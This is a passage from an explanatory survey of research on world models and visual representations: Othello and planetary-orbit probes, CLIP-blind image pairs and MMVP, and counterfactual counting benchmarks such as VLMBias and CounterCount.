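The next table shows these models' results on the inductive bias probe. "Untrained" means a network of the same design that started from random settings and was trained only on the small fine-tuning datasets. Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that, like recurrent networks, carry a running summary. The last two columns split the pretrained models' D-IB by whether the two boards allow the same moves.

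| Model | R-IB, untrained → pretrained | D-IB, untrained → pretrained | D-IB, same legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (basic recurrent network) | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
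| Mamba-2 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Learning to play Othello made all five models worse at separating different boards. For most of them, this is partly because the untrained version guessed almost at random, which produces a high D-IB and a low R-IB. That doesn't explain the transformer's result. After millions of games, it was no better at treating identical boards alike (its R-IB hardly changed), and it merged different boards more often (its D-IB fell from 0.843 to 0.624).

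The models merged boards with the same legal moves more than other boards, as expected if they generalise by the next-token partition. For the transformer, the D-IB was 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for other pairs. The gap was statistically significant for every model.

But the partition explains little of the total merging. The transformer's overall D-IB of 0.624 averages over both kinds of pair and is almost identical to the figure for pairs with different legal moves, so only about one pair in a hundred can have had the same legal moves. Nearly all of the merging was between boards that allow different moves. Boards whose legal moves differ by a single square count as different here, so a looser version of the hypothesis might explain more. The sample was also narrow. The team took all its test inputs from 210 ten-move openings, all reorderings of one another, to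 stop a model from scoring well just by recognising the same moves in another order. Other stages of the game might give different results.

A separate experiment gives more direct evidence that the merging follows legal moves. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models to output the full board. The Mamba models often got some discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true one. The team describes these models as recovering "enough of" the board to calculate the legal moves. Some of these matches could be luck, since not every disc affects which moves are legal. But luck probably doesn't explain most of them, because in the board-editing tests described below, changing the colour of one disc altered the set of legal moves by about 2.7 squares on average.

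Pretraining also helped with other questions about the board. For example, the pretrained transformer was 95.6% accurate at judging whether black or white had more discs, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. Vafa and colleagues report that models with better scores on their two measures did better on such tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. The transformer is an exception, since its untrained version had better scores but lower accuracy. The RNN is another, with the highest D-IB of the pretrained models but the lowest accuracy on the disc-counting task. So a model with a low D-IB may still have learned something useful about the board.

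### Reading the board from the network

Earlier work had found that networks trained on Othello games represent the board internally. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games, until only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal. Memorisation can't explain this, because when the team removed every game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings from the training data, the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

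Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, was wrong on more than 20% of squares. A small neural network used as a probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 25% when applied to an untrained network.

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probe had been trained to detect the wrong property. When the probe was trained to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, its accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. This encoding suits the training task because which moves are legal depends on whose turn it is. Anyone relying on the linear black/white probe would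 have wrongly concluded that the network has no simple code for the board.

A high probe score can partly reflect information already present in the input. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examined four well-known probing studies, including one on Othello, by comparing their results with predictions made from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others. Nanda and colleagues had included a simpler comparison, in which always guessing the most likely colour for each square at that point in the game was right about 62% of the time, far less often than their probe.

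The Li and Nanda teams both showed that the network also uses its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" inside the network by adding the probe's direction to its representations. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board and found an average of 0.10 errors, down from 2.72 without the edit.

The network probably combines its representation of the board with shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, it often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, because a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves as the board fills up. But editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions.

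A network can encode the board and use it to choose moves but not to generalise, partly because the tests for these abilities measure different things. *MetaOthello* (2026) uses a definition common in interpretability research, in which a world model is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of the process that produced the data. The Othello networks meet this definition. The inductive bias probe measures whether the state also guides what a network learns next, which the definition doesn't require.

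The tests also use very different amounts of data. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games for training their linear probe, which needed around 100,000 examples to settle. The inductive bias probe gives a model 100 examples. Suppose a network represents each position on the line by two numbers, a large one for the legal moves and a small one for the exact position. Position 2 might be (10, 0.2) and position 4 (10, 0.4). A probe with plenty of data can learn to read the second number and tell the positions apart. But when fine-tuning adjusts a weighted sum of these numbers by gradient descent, each weight changes in proportion to the number it multiplies. After one step on an example from position 2, the first number changes the output for that example by an amount proportional to 10² = 100, and the second by 0.2² = 0.04. The network will therefore apply position 2's label to position 4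 long before the small difference has any effect.

Real Othello networks may not be arranged like this. The board-reading studies and the inductive bias study also used different networks, so together they show that the two findings are compatible but not that both hold for the same model.

### Planets and false laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment replaces the game with astronomy. Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to problems other than orbits:

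F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Would a network trained to predict positions learn anything like Newton's law?

The team simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters (adjustable settings) to predict the next position of each body. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (an R² above 0.9999). But on a version of the inductive bias probe for continuous quantities, the model often made similar predictions for systems in very different physical states, and different predictions for systems in very similar ones.

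They also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force, using thousands of simulated solar systems, and applied it to five samples of new data. They then ran symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on each sample. The search found a different false law for each sample. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five laws did not include distance. As a check, the team gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search then recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

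Symbolic regression returns a formula even when no simple one fits, so the five strange laws are better evidence that the model's force predictions follow no simple rule than that the model contains five theories of gravity.

Positions alone also can't reveal the planet's mass, m₁, because a light planet's path around a heavy star hardly depends on it. To allow for this, the team included the force at two moments from every test system in the fine-tuning data, so the model only had to work out the distance. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, but its force predictions still gave a false law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

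These networks are smaller and more narrowly trained than general-purpose language models, so Vafa and colleagues also tried a smaller version of the test on three leading models of mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's path and 10 of 450 force values, without being told they were forces, and had to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression again failed to find Newton's law. The test used only five solar systems and no fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence even about those models, which newer ones have since replaced.

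### Can fine-tuning destroy what it is meant to measure?

The inductive bias probe changes the model it tests. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that this can hide information the model had encoded. They repeated the orbit experiment and tried to read the force with a linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the probe's output correlated at 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had partly computed the force.

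Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning greatly changed the representations in the deeper layers. The most altered neurons tracked speed and distance less closely than before, but still tracked mass. The team attributes this to narrow fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits Vafa and colleagues' experiment on our solar system, which has only one star. It is less convincing for the five false laws, because the fine-tuning data for those came from 9,000 systems with star masses from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's.

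Fine-tuning can mislead in the opposite direction too. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova poorly. Linear probes for the explosion's internal energy reached correlations of about 0.2 at best. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned the task during the test.

The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data, so a single pair of scores doesn't describe the model alone. When Vafa and colleagues gave the pretrained Othello transformer 10 examples instead of 100, its D-IB dropped to 0.363. With 500 examples, its D-IB rose to 0.853, but its R-IB fell to 0.578. The number of training steps made much less difference.

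A probe on an unchanged orbit model tests whether the model encodes the force in a form a scientist can extract. But people often fine-tune pretrained models on a small dataset before using them. If fine-tuning discards the force, the adapted model will fail even though the original encoded it.

### Changing what the model learns

Later work on orbits suggests that the grouping a model learns depends heavily on its design. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the orbit model that Vafa and colleagues released. That model divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treats every bin as a separate token, so at the start of training neighbouring bins are as unrelated as distant ones. Training only partly taught the model which bins are close together. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from its token's embedding had an R² of 0.86, and points on a circular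 orbit broke up into four blurred clumps.

Liu and colleagues then trained new models on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs to keep small errors from building up. What these models encoded depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100 positions, a linear probe could recover the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it could recover the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The models given 100 positions made better predictions, so training for prediction does not favor Newton's force-based description over Kepler's ellipses. However, all the simulated planets orbited a star of the same mass, so the models never had to distinguish heavy stars from light ones.

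Another approach changes the training target. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a transformer to predict its own next representation as well as the next token, using its current representation and the token that comes next. The five-position line shows why this should discourage merging. If positions 2 and 3 had the same representation, the model would have to predict the same next representation for both after a move to the left. But those moves lead to positions 1 and 2, which allow different moves and so need different representations. Merging 2 with 3 would therefore increase the model's prediction error, even though they allow the same next moves.

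Researchers can also supply the missing distinctions directly. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained planetary models to predict both the next position and angular momentum, a quantity that stays constant along an orbit. This improved the models' forecasts, although the part of the network that predicted angular momentum played no role in producing them. But they also found that making a physical quantity easier to read from a model does not necessarily make its long-range forecasts more reliable.

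## How an image encoder can make clearly different pictures look alike

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Developers often build one by joining an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into numbers, to a language model that processes those numbers along with the user's question. Many use the image encoder from CLIP, the network whose embeddings Domino used to group photographs. This encoder can produce almost the same numbers for two clearly different pictures, and researchers disagree about how much the language model can still do with the small difference.

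### Learning from captions

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on pictures with captions from the web. Training compares every picture in a batch with every caption in it. For picture i, the loss is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of picture i and caption j, and τ controls how much weight goes to wrong captions that are almost as similar to the picture as the right one. The same formula, with pictures and captions swapped, applies to each caption. The loss falls as a picture's embedding becomes more similar to its own caption's embedding relative to those of the other captions in the batch. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) points out that this rewards correct pairings without training the model to give a picture and its caption the same representation.

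Suppose a batch contains a photograph captioned "my dog at the beach", along with pictures of a bus and a wedding cake. To pick the right caption for the dog photograph, the encoder needs to represent the dog and perhaps the beach. The direction the dog faces makes no difference, because none of the captions mention it. The encoder could give the same embedding to this photograph and one of the same dog facing the other way and still pick the right caption, just as a model of the five-position line could merge positions 2 and 3 and still predict the next move.

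Captions rarely describe where things are. *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) cites a count of LAION-2B, a large public collection of captioned web images, in which prepositions of place made up less than 0.22% of the data. The training loss doesn't penalise the encoder for keeping details about position, so some may survive. But the embedding has to summarise the whole picture, which leaves less room for each part. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) found that the more objects a photograph contains, the further its embedding lies from the label of any one of them. Beyond six to eight objects, random noise was about as close to those labels as the photograph was.

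DINOv2 is an image encoder trained on pictures without captions. Such training typically rewards a network for giving matching outputs to altered copies of one picture, such as different crops. It may also hide parts of the picture and have the network predict what belongs there. This can reward the network for encoding details that no caption would include, so DINOv2 is a useful reference model for finding what CLIP misses.

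### The search for CLIP-blind pairs

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched two large image collections, ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, for pairs of pictures a and b that met two conditions:

cos(CLIP(a), CLIP(b)) > 0.95 and cos(DINOv2(a), DINOv2(b)) < 0.6

They called these CLIP-blind pairs. The researchers then picked out a difference in each pair by eye and wrote a simple question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model sees one picture at a time and gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both, so random guessing scores 25%.

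Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly on average, so they got between 91% and 96% of the pairs right. In late 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4V got 38.7% of the pairs right. Google's Gemini also scored above 25%, but LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and Google's Bard all scored below it. Newer models have long since replaced all of these, but the benchmark is still in use. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026), for example, uses it to test whether models notice fine visual details.

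A score near 25% doesn't necessarily mean that a model is guessing. When Li, Koh and Du retested a small version of LLaVA-1.5, after correcting some labels, it answered 61.7% of the questions and 25.3% of the pairs correctly. It therefore got both answers right in 38 pairs, one right in 109 and neither right in 3. Since the two pictures in a pair have opposite correct answers, LLaVA-1.5 must have given the same answer to both pictures in the 109 pairs, so it didn't respond to most of the differences. When its answers did differ, they were both right in 38 of 41 pairs, whereas a model guessing at random would be right in about half of such pairs.

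Tong and colleagues also changed the order of the answer options for GPT-4V, and its score stayed about the same, at 40.3%. They took this as evidence that the problem lies in vision and not in the language model. The test does rule out a habit of choosing the first option, but a language model that received the right detail and ignored it would do equally badly in either order.

### Which differences CLIP misses

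To find out what the questions had in common, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 sort them into nine visual patterns:

- orientation and direction
- presence of specific features
- state and condition (such as whether a flag is blowing in the wind)
- quantity and count
- position and relation to other things
- colour and appearance
- structure and physical characteristics
- text
- viewpoint and perspective

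They then tested ten CLIP-type models directly, using 15 pairs of pictures for each pattern. Given two pictures and two captions, a model had to match each caption to its picture. The original CLIP model got 19.3% of the pairs right and the best model 39.3%. The largest, with 5 billion parameters, got 33.3%. Larger models and more training data clearly improved results on only two patterns, colour and state. On the orientation pattern, no model got more than 4 of the 15 pairs right.

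With so few pairs, the scores for single patterns are very noisy. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting them individually, because one pair changes a score by 6.67 points. For example, moving to a higher-resolution version of the original CLIP lowered its colour score from 53.3% (8 pairs) to 20.0% (3 pairs). The overall weakness is better established than the ranking of the patterns. It can also be reduced, as the same paper lists three newer methods that raise CLIP's scores by using feedback from a large generative model.

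The encoder's weaknesses may carry over to the full vision-language model. Across the nine patterns, CLIP's scores correlated with those of LLaVA-1.5 at 0.87 and with those of InstructBLIP at 0.71. Both models use a CLIP encoder, and Tong and colleagues concluded that they inherit its failures. This is plausible, but with only nine patterns, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.71 correlation runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Bard and Gemini also had correlations above 0.7, although Google had not disclosed that they used CLIP. These models may have had similar encoders, or some patterns may be hard for most models. GPT-4V's correlation was only 0.31.

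### Adding DINOv2 to the model

If the encoder limits the model, better visual input should improve its performance. Tong and colleagues tried two ways of giving LLaVA representations from both CLIP and DINOv2. One adds the two sets of numbers in a chosen proportion. The other, called interleaving, keeps them separate and alternates between them, so the language model receives both for each part of the picture. The last column gives scores on a separate test of how well a model follows instructions.

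| Model | Visual input | MMVP pairs correct (%) | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | CLIP | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| LLaVA | 25% CLIP, 75% DINOv2, added | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| LLaVA | DINOv2 | 13.4 | 68.5 |
| LLaVA | CLIP and DINOv2, interleaved | 16.7 | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP | 24.7 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP and DINOv2, interleaved | 31.3 | 81.8 |

DINOv2 helped, and interleaving avoided most of the decline in instruction following. MAE, another encoder trained without captions, improved LLaVA-1.5 almost as much as DINOv2 in a lower-resolution test (27.3%, compared with 28.0%). This suggests that DINOv2's gain isn't mainly due to how the benchmark was built, even though the search kept only pairs that DINOv2 separates.

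The table also suggests that the encoder is not the only cause of the errors. DINOv2 gives very different embeddings to the two images in every benchmark pair, yet LLaVA with DINOv2 alone got only 13.4% of the pairs right. LLaVA-1.5 scored about 19 points higher than LLaVA when both used CLIP, a larger gain than either model got from adding DINOv2. LLaVA-1.5 has a newer language model and much more training data for answering questions about images. Higher resolution explains little of its gain, because it raised the older LLaVA's score only to 6.0%. So better use of CLIP's output mattered at least as much as a better encoder.

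### The dispute over cosine similarity

Li, Koh and Du argue that a high cosine similarity between two embeddings doesn't show that the encoder has lost the difference between the pictures. They give the example of (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10), which have a cosine similarity of 0.989. Subtracting the last entry from the first gives −2 for one and 2 for the other, so even a very simple later step could separate them.

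They tested this on What'sUp, a set of paired photographs that differ only in how two household objects are arranged. For example, a mug might be to the left of a plate in one picture and to the right in the other. For each pair, CLIP had to choose between two captions and LLaVA-1.5 had to answer a question. Both models used the same image encoder, which the developers of LLaVA-1.5 left unchanged. The figures are the percentage of pairs for which the model got both pictures right.

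| What changes (set of photographs) | Average CLIP similarity | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right (A) | 0.995 | 1.9 | 98.1 |
| On or under (A) | 0.971 | 23.3 | 60.2 |
| Left or right (B) | 0.955 | 10.8 | 100 |
| In front or behind (B) | 0.902 | 7.8 | 97.1 |

LLaVA-1.5 did almost perfectly on the pairs that CLIP's embeddings placed closest together. It did worst on the "on or under" pairs, whose embeddings were less similar. In these tests, cosine similarity poorly predicted which pairs the full model could distinguish.

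The high similarity between the two pictures' embeddings helps explain why CLIP fails. If two embeddings are scaled to length 1, the straight-line distance between them is √(2 − 2cos), which is 0.1 for a similarity of 0.995. No caption's score can differ by more than that between the two pictures. If the caption with "left" scores slightly higher than the other caption for one picture, it will usually score higher for the other picture too. In the first row of the table, CLIP got 49.0% of single pictures right but only 1.9% of pairs, which implies that it chose the same caption for both pictures in a pair 94% of the time.

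CLIP's encoder divides a picture into small squares called patches and computes a representation of each, as well as one summary embedding. CLIP compares the summary with captions, and the similarity figures of Tong and colleagues also concern the summary, but LLaVA-1.5 receives the 576 patch representations instead. Its success therefore shows that the encoder preserves information about left and right somewhere, but not necessarily in the summary. In a later version of their paper, Li, Koh and Du make this point and name the patches and their positions as one reason for LLaVA-1.5's advantage. More suitable training data wasn't enough for CLIP, which stayed near chance after further training on the data used for LLaVA-1.5.

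The later version also shows that a system can do much better if it knows the question when it summarises the picture. The team converted LLaVA-1.5 into a model that, like CLIP, produces one embedding and compares it with captions. The converted model got 95.1% of the first set of left-right pairs correct when the prompt included a question such as whether the mug is to the left or right of the plate, but none when the prompt only asked it to represent the image. On MMVP, it scored 30.0% with the question and 9.3% without. A summary made in advance has to serve every possible question, so it may well leave out the detail a particular question depends on.

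LLaVA-1.5 still did poorly on MMVP, giving the same answer to both pictures in most pairs. Li, Koh and Du looked for signs that it had received the missing details. In one test, they computed the model's word probabilities with and without the picture and boosted the words that the picture made more likely. This raised the MMVP score by 6 points, about as much as interleaving DINOv2 had. In another, they compared the model's outputs for the two pictures and counted even a slight difference in the right direction as a success. By this measure, LLaVA-1.5 scored 23.3 points above chance and CLIP 14 points above. Some of the details were therefore encoded but had too little influence to change the answer. The remaining errors could come from the encoder.

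### How much the language model can repair

A language model might also make up for weak visual representations by combining information from different parts of a picture. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, using 567 photographs with 2,840 marked parts of animals and people. Such parts, a cat's ear for example, can be hard to recognise without seeing the rest of the body. For each part, they converted the language model's internal numbers for the image patches showing it into a ranking of words, and checked how high the correct word ranked.

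The researchers then blocked the exchange of information between the marked part and the rest of the picture. Blocking it only in the language model made little difference, so the encoder's output already contained most of the information needed. Blocking it in both the encoder and the language model made the scores fall sharply. Blocking it only in the encoder caused a much smaller drop, because the language model could still connect the ear with the cat.

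How much the language model recovered depended on which of the encoder's layers were blocked. The largest model tested, a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, compensated almost completely for blocking in the last 6 of the encoder's 24 layers. When the last 18 were blocked, it recovered hardly more than when all 24 were. Takishita and colleagues conclude that the early layers extract visual features that a language model can't reconstruct. The experiment also left the rest of the picture available as a source of clues, whereas if none of the patches record which way a dog faces, the language model has nothing to recover it from. Because the study used a single dataset and artificial damage, it is better evidence that repair is possible than of how often it happens in normal use.

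In *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected 101 images using pairs with CLIP similarities between 0.96 and 0.99, and asked about the same detail in several ways. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than GPT-4V, answered 60.4% of the yes/no questions correctly but described the detail correctly in 84.2% of cases. GPT-4o could therefore describe at least some of the details it got wrong in the yes/no questions. Zhao and colleagues call this laziness, but the correct answer to every yes/no question was "no", so a tendency to agree with the questioner would produce the same gap.

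### What the reference model and thresholds decide

The search for CLIP-blind pairs can find only differences that the reference model, DINOv2, represents. If CLIP and DINOv2 both represent two pictures as nearly the same, the pair fails the second condition and no human reviews it. Training without captions can also discard details, because the network learns to ignore whatever changes between altered copies of a picture. If those changes include mirroring, for example, the network is less likely to represent which way a dog faces. The opposite search, for pairs that DINOv2 represents as similar and CLIP represents as different, would reveal other blind spots.

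A low DINOv2 similarity also doesn't identify which difference caused it. Two photographs of dogs facing opposite ways may also differ in background, lighting and breed. The researchers chose which difference to ask about by looking at the pictures, so they may have chosen one that DINOv2 doesn't detect either.

CLIP's similarities are often high, so a threshold of 0.95 is less strict than it sounds. *Diversity and Diffusion* reports values of about 0.70 to 0.90 between captions, and similarly high ones between images. This can happen when all the embeddings share a large common part. Suppose each embedding has a common part of length 3 and, at right angles to it, an individual part of length 1. Two pictures whose individual parts are at right angles to each other then have a similarity of 9/10 = 0.9, and two whose individual parts are 60 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.95. Subtracting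 the common part before comparing pictures would therefore change which pairs count as merged.

*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) argues that the distribution of cosine similarities is not a reliable sign of a defect. In SigLIP, a CLIP-type model, many pairs of images from the same class are less similar than some pairs from different classes. For example, two pictures of cats might be less similar than a picture of a cat and one of a dog. SigLIP 2, whose training also compares images with images, has nearly the same pattern. The paper regards this as normal for an encoder that must serve many purposes, since two pictures can be alike in one respect and different in another. This weakens any conclusion drawn from similarity alone, but the wrong answers on MMVP are still errors, however the similarities are interpreted.

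*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) uses the same figure for the opposite purpose. It tests whether models notice when one image replaces another, and cites an average CLIP similarity of 0.95 as evidence that its paired images look alike. It supports this with two other measures of visual similarity, while Tong and colleagues used DINOv2 to show that their pairs look different. The CLIP figure alone doesn't show whether two pictures differ only slightly or differ a lot in ways that barely affect the score.

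The search also doesn't measure how common the problem is. ImageNet has more than a million photographs, which form hundreds of billions of pairs, so 150 striking examples could exist even if CLIP rarely gave similar encodings to pictures that look different.

A test that changes one property of a picture and keeps the rest fixed needs no reference model. What'sUp does this with the positions of objects, and *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) does it with simple drawn shapes. When the caption specified a shape and the colour stayed the same, CLIP most often confused pentagons with hexagons, and it also frequently confused stars with triangles. Such a test shows exactly which difference the model missed and how often, but only for the properties the testers chose to vary.

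## When a model encodes a detail but answers from the category

A model that recognises a dog can usually say how many legs it has without counting them, because nearly all dogs have four. That method gives the wrong answer on a counterfactual image, which shows a familiar subject with an unfamiliar property. If a model answers "four" for a five-legged dog, it has given the usual answer for dogs, and the extra leg has not changed it. The altered part of a counterfactual image is often large and obvious, unlike the differences in the CLIP-blind pairs, which an encoder barely represents. The model may therefore encode the fifth leg and still answer from the category.

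### Extra legs and extra stripes

In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues built a set of such images, called VLMBias, and tested five leading models of the time on it: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They added a leg to 91 animals and a stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and made similar small changes to flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions. They asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has.

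On 66 unaltered pictures, all five models answered every question correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar count. Animals were among the hardest, with an accuracy of 1.01% for three-legged birds and 2.50% for five-legged mammals. Poor counting probably caused some of the errors on tasks with large numbers, like the pieces on a chessboard, but it is a much less likely explanation for the errors on three-legged birds.

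One task didn't depend on outside knowledge. The researchers drew grids of cells in which the number of dots or tally marks followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. When asked about that cell, the models often gave the number that fitted the pattern. So a model can pick up a category from the picture and then apply it to a member that doesn't fit.

Masking the background raised accuracy by 21.09 percentage points, and Vo and colleagues conclude that the surroundings prompt the familiar answer. A plain background also makes the subject easier to see, which could explain part of the gain. Writing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" on a four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

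Each optical illusion had two versions, the original and one where the correct answer was reversed. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two equal circles appear to differ in size, and in the altered version they do differ. The models performed at chance across the two versions. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports the same pattern in its own tests, where many models kept their answer when a classic illusion was changed. A high score on the originals alone may therefore reflect memory of famous illusions.

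### CounterCount

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses small counts, so that errors are less likely to come from poor counting. An image generator drew an ordinary picture, then changed the number of one part while keeping the rest of the scene the same, for example giving a giraffe five heads or a car six wheels. The researchers checked each result by hand and had the generator redo the failures, which produced 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures covering 379 subjects.

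The study covered 16 vision-language models, 14 with open weights and two closed ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Each question had four options, including the usual count and the count in the altered picture. For a parrot with four legs, the options were two, three, four and five. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%.

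On the altered pictures, 39.1% of the models' answers gave the usual count and 11.4% gave one of the other two wrong numbers. The usual count therefore made up 77% of the errors, compared with about 33% if the models had picked among the three wrong options at random. The multiple-choice format doesn't explain this, because when models had to supply the number themselves, 39.3% of their answers on altered pictures still gave the usual count and 46.8% were correct.

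Accuracy on ordinary pictures poorly predicted whether a model was counting. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered pictures right, while the open model Gemma 4 31B got 64.6% of them right. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, but they did worse in the Gemma 3 family.

Counting ability still mattered, since accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the correct answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy did not fall this way on ordinary pictures, where recognizing the subject is enough to give the right count. Models also gave the usual count more often after a part was removed (64–67% of the time) than after one was added (22–36%). Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook. Models may also answer "four" for a horse with three visible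 legs because, in most such photographs, the fourth leg is hidden behind another.

The comparison favors people in two ways. Each human score is the majority vote of 25 people, which removes most individual slips, while each model answered once. People also had to pass a trial beforehand in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew to expect unusual counts, and the models had no such preparation. Still, a person can easily see that a dog has two tails, so these differences are unlikely to account for a gap of 48 points.

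### Attempts to make the models count

CounterCount then tested what triggers the usual count. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference. The paper infers that the knowledge must come from the visual side and not from the wording. The result shows that the picture alone is enough to trigger the answer, but the knowledge could still be stored in the language model, which might recognise the parrot from the encoder's output and then retrieve the number of legs parrots have.

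Four other changes to the input or the model each helped a little. The table gives their average effects on altered pictures, in percentage points.

| Change | Models tested | Accuracy | Answers giving the usual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warning that some images have unrealistic counts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Switching on reasoning | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
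| Increasing attention to the parts to be counted | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

The attention experiment most directly concerns unused detail. Attention is the weight that each picture patch or word receives in a transformer's averages. In the two models the team examined, patches showing the counted parts received more attention when the answer was correct, 35.2% more in Qwen3-VL-8B and 19.6% more in Gemma 3 4B. This correlation could arise because some pictures are easier, so the researchers also changed the attention directly.

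The model computes attention weights by exponentiating scores and dividing each result by their total. Adding log α to a score therefore multiplies that item's weight by α before the division. Suppose the legs receive 10% of the attention and everything else receives 90%. With α = 3, the legs' share becomes 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. This gives the model no new information about the picture, so if the answer improves, the model must already have encoded the information it needed.

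Accuracy rose in all 14 models, but the researchers tried 12 combinations of settings for each model and reported the best result, which they call an upper bound. Choosing the best of 12 tends to produce some gain by luck alone. The smallest gain, 0.9 points for Gemma 4 31B, amounts to five pictures out of 554, while the largest, 5.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, amounts to 32 and is harder to attribute to luck.

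Both this experiment and the blurring also relied on a person to mark the parts to be counted. Blurring everything except the legs was meant to stop the model from recognising the subject, but it also showed the model where to look. Either effect could explain the improvement.

The reasoning result is weak evidence about the strongest models. The team turned reasoning on only for two Qwen 3.5 and two Gemma 4 models, in a single run each, and left it off for the others, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Vo and colleagues tested three reasoning models, and the best, o4-mini, scored only 20.25% on VLMBias. On a subset of their questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. They attribute the fall to overthinking, but models may also reason longest on the questions that are hardest for them.

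None of the four changes closed more than about a tenth of the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered pictures. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that models favour prior knowledge over visual evidence "rather than failing to encode that evidence". Their experiments support the first claim better than the second. The high share of usual counts shows that the category strongly influences the answer. The small gains from attention show that some of the missing detail was available, but most errors remained. In those cases, the model may not have encoded the detail, or this rather blunt method may have failed to bring it out.

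### Whether the encoder keeps the detail

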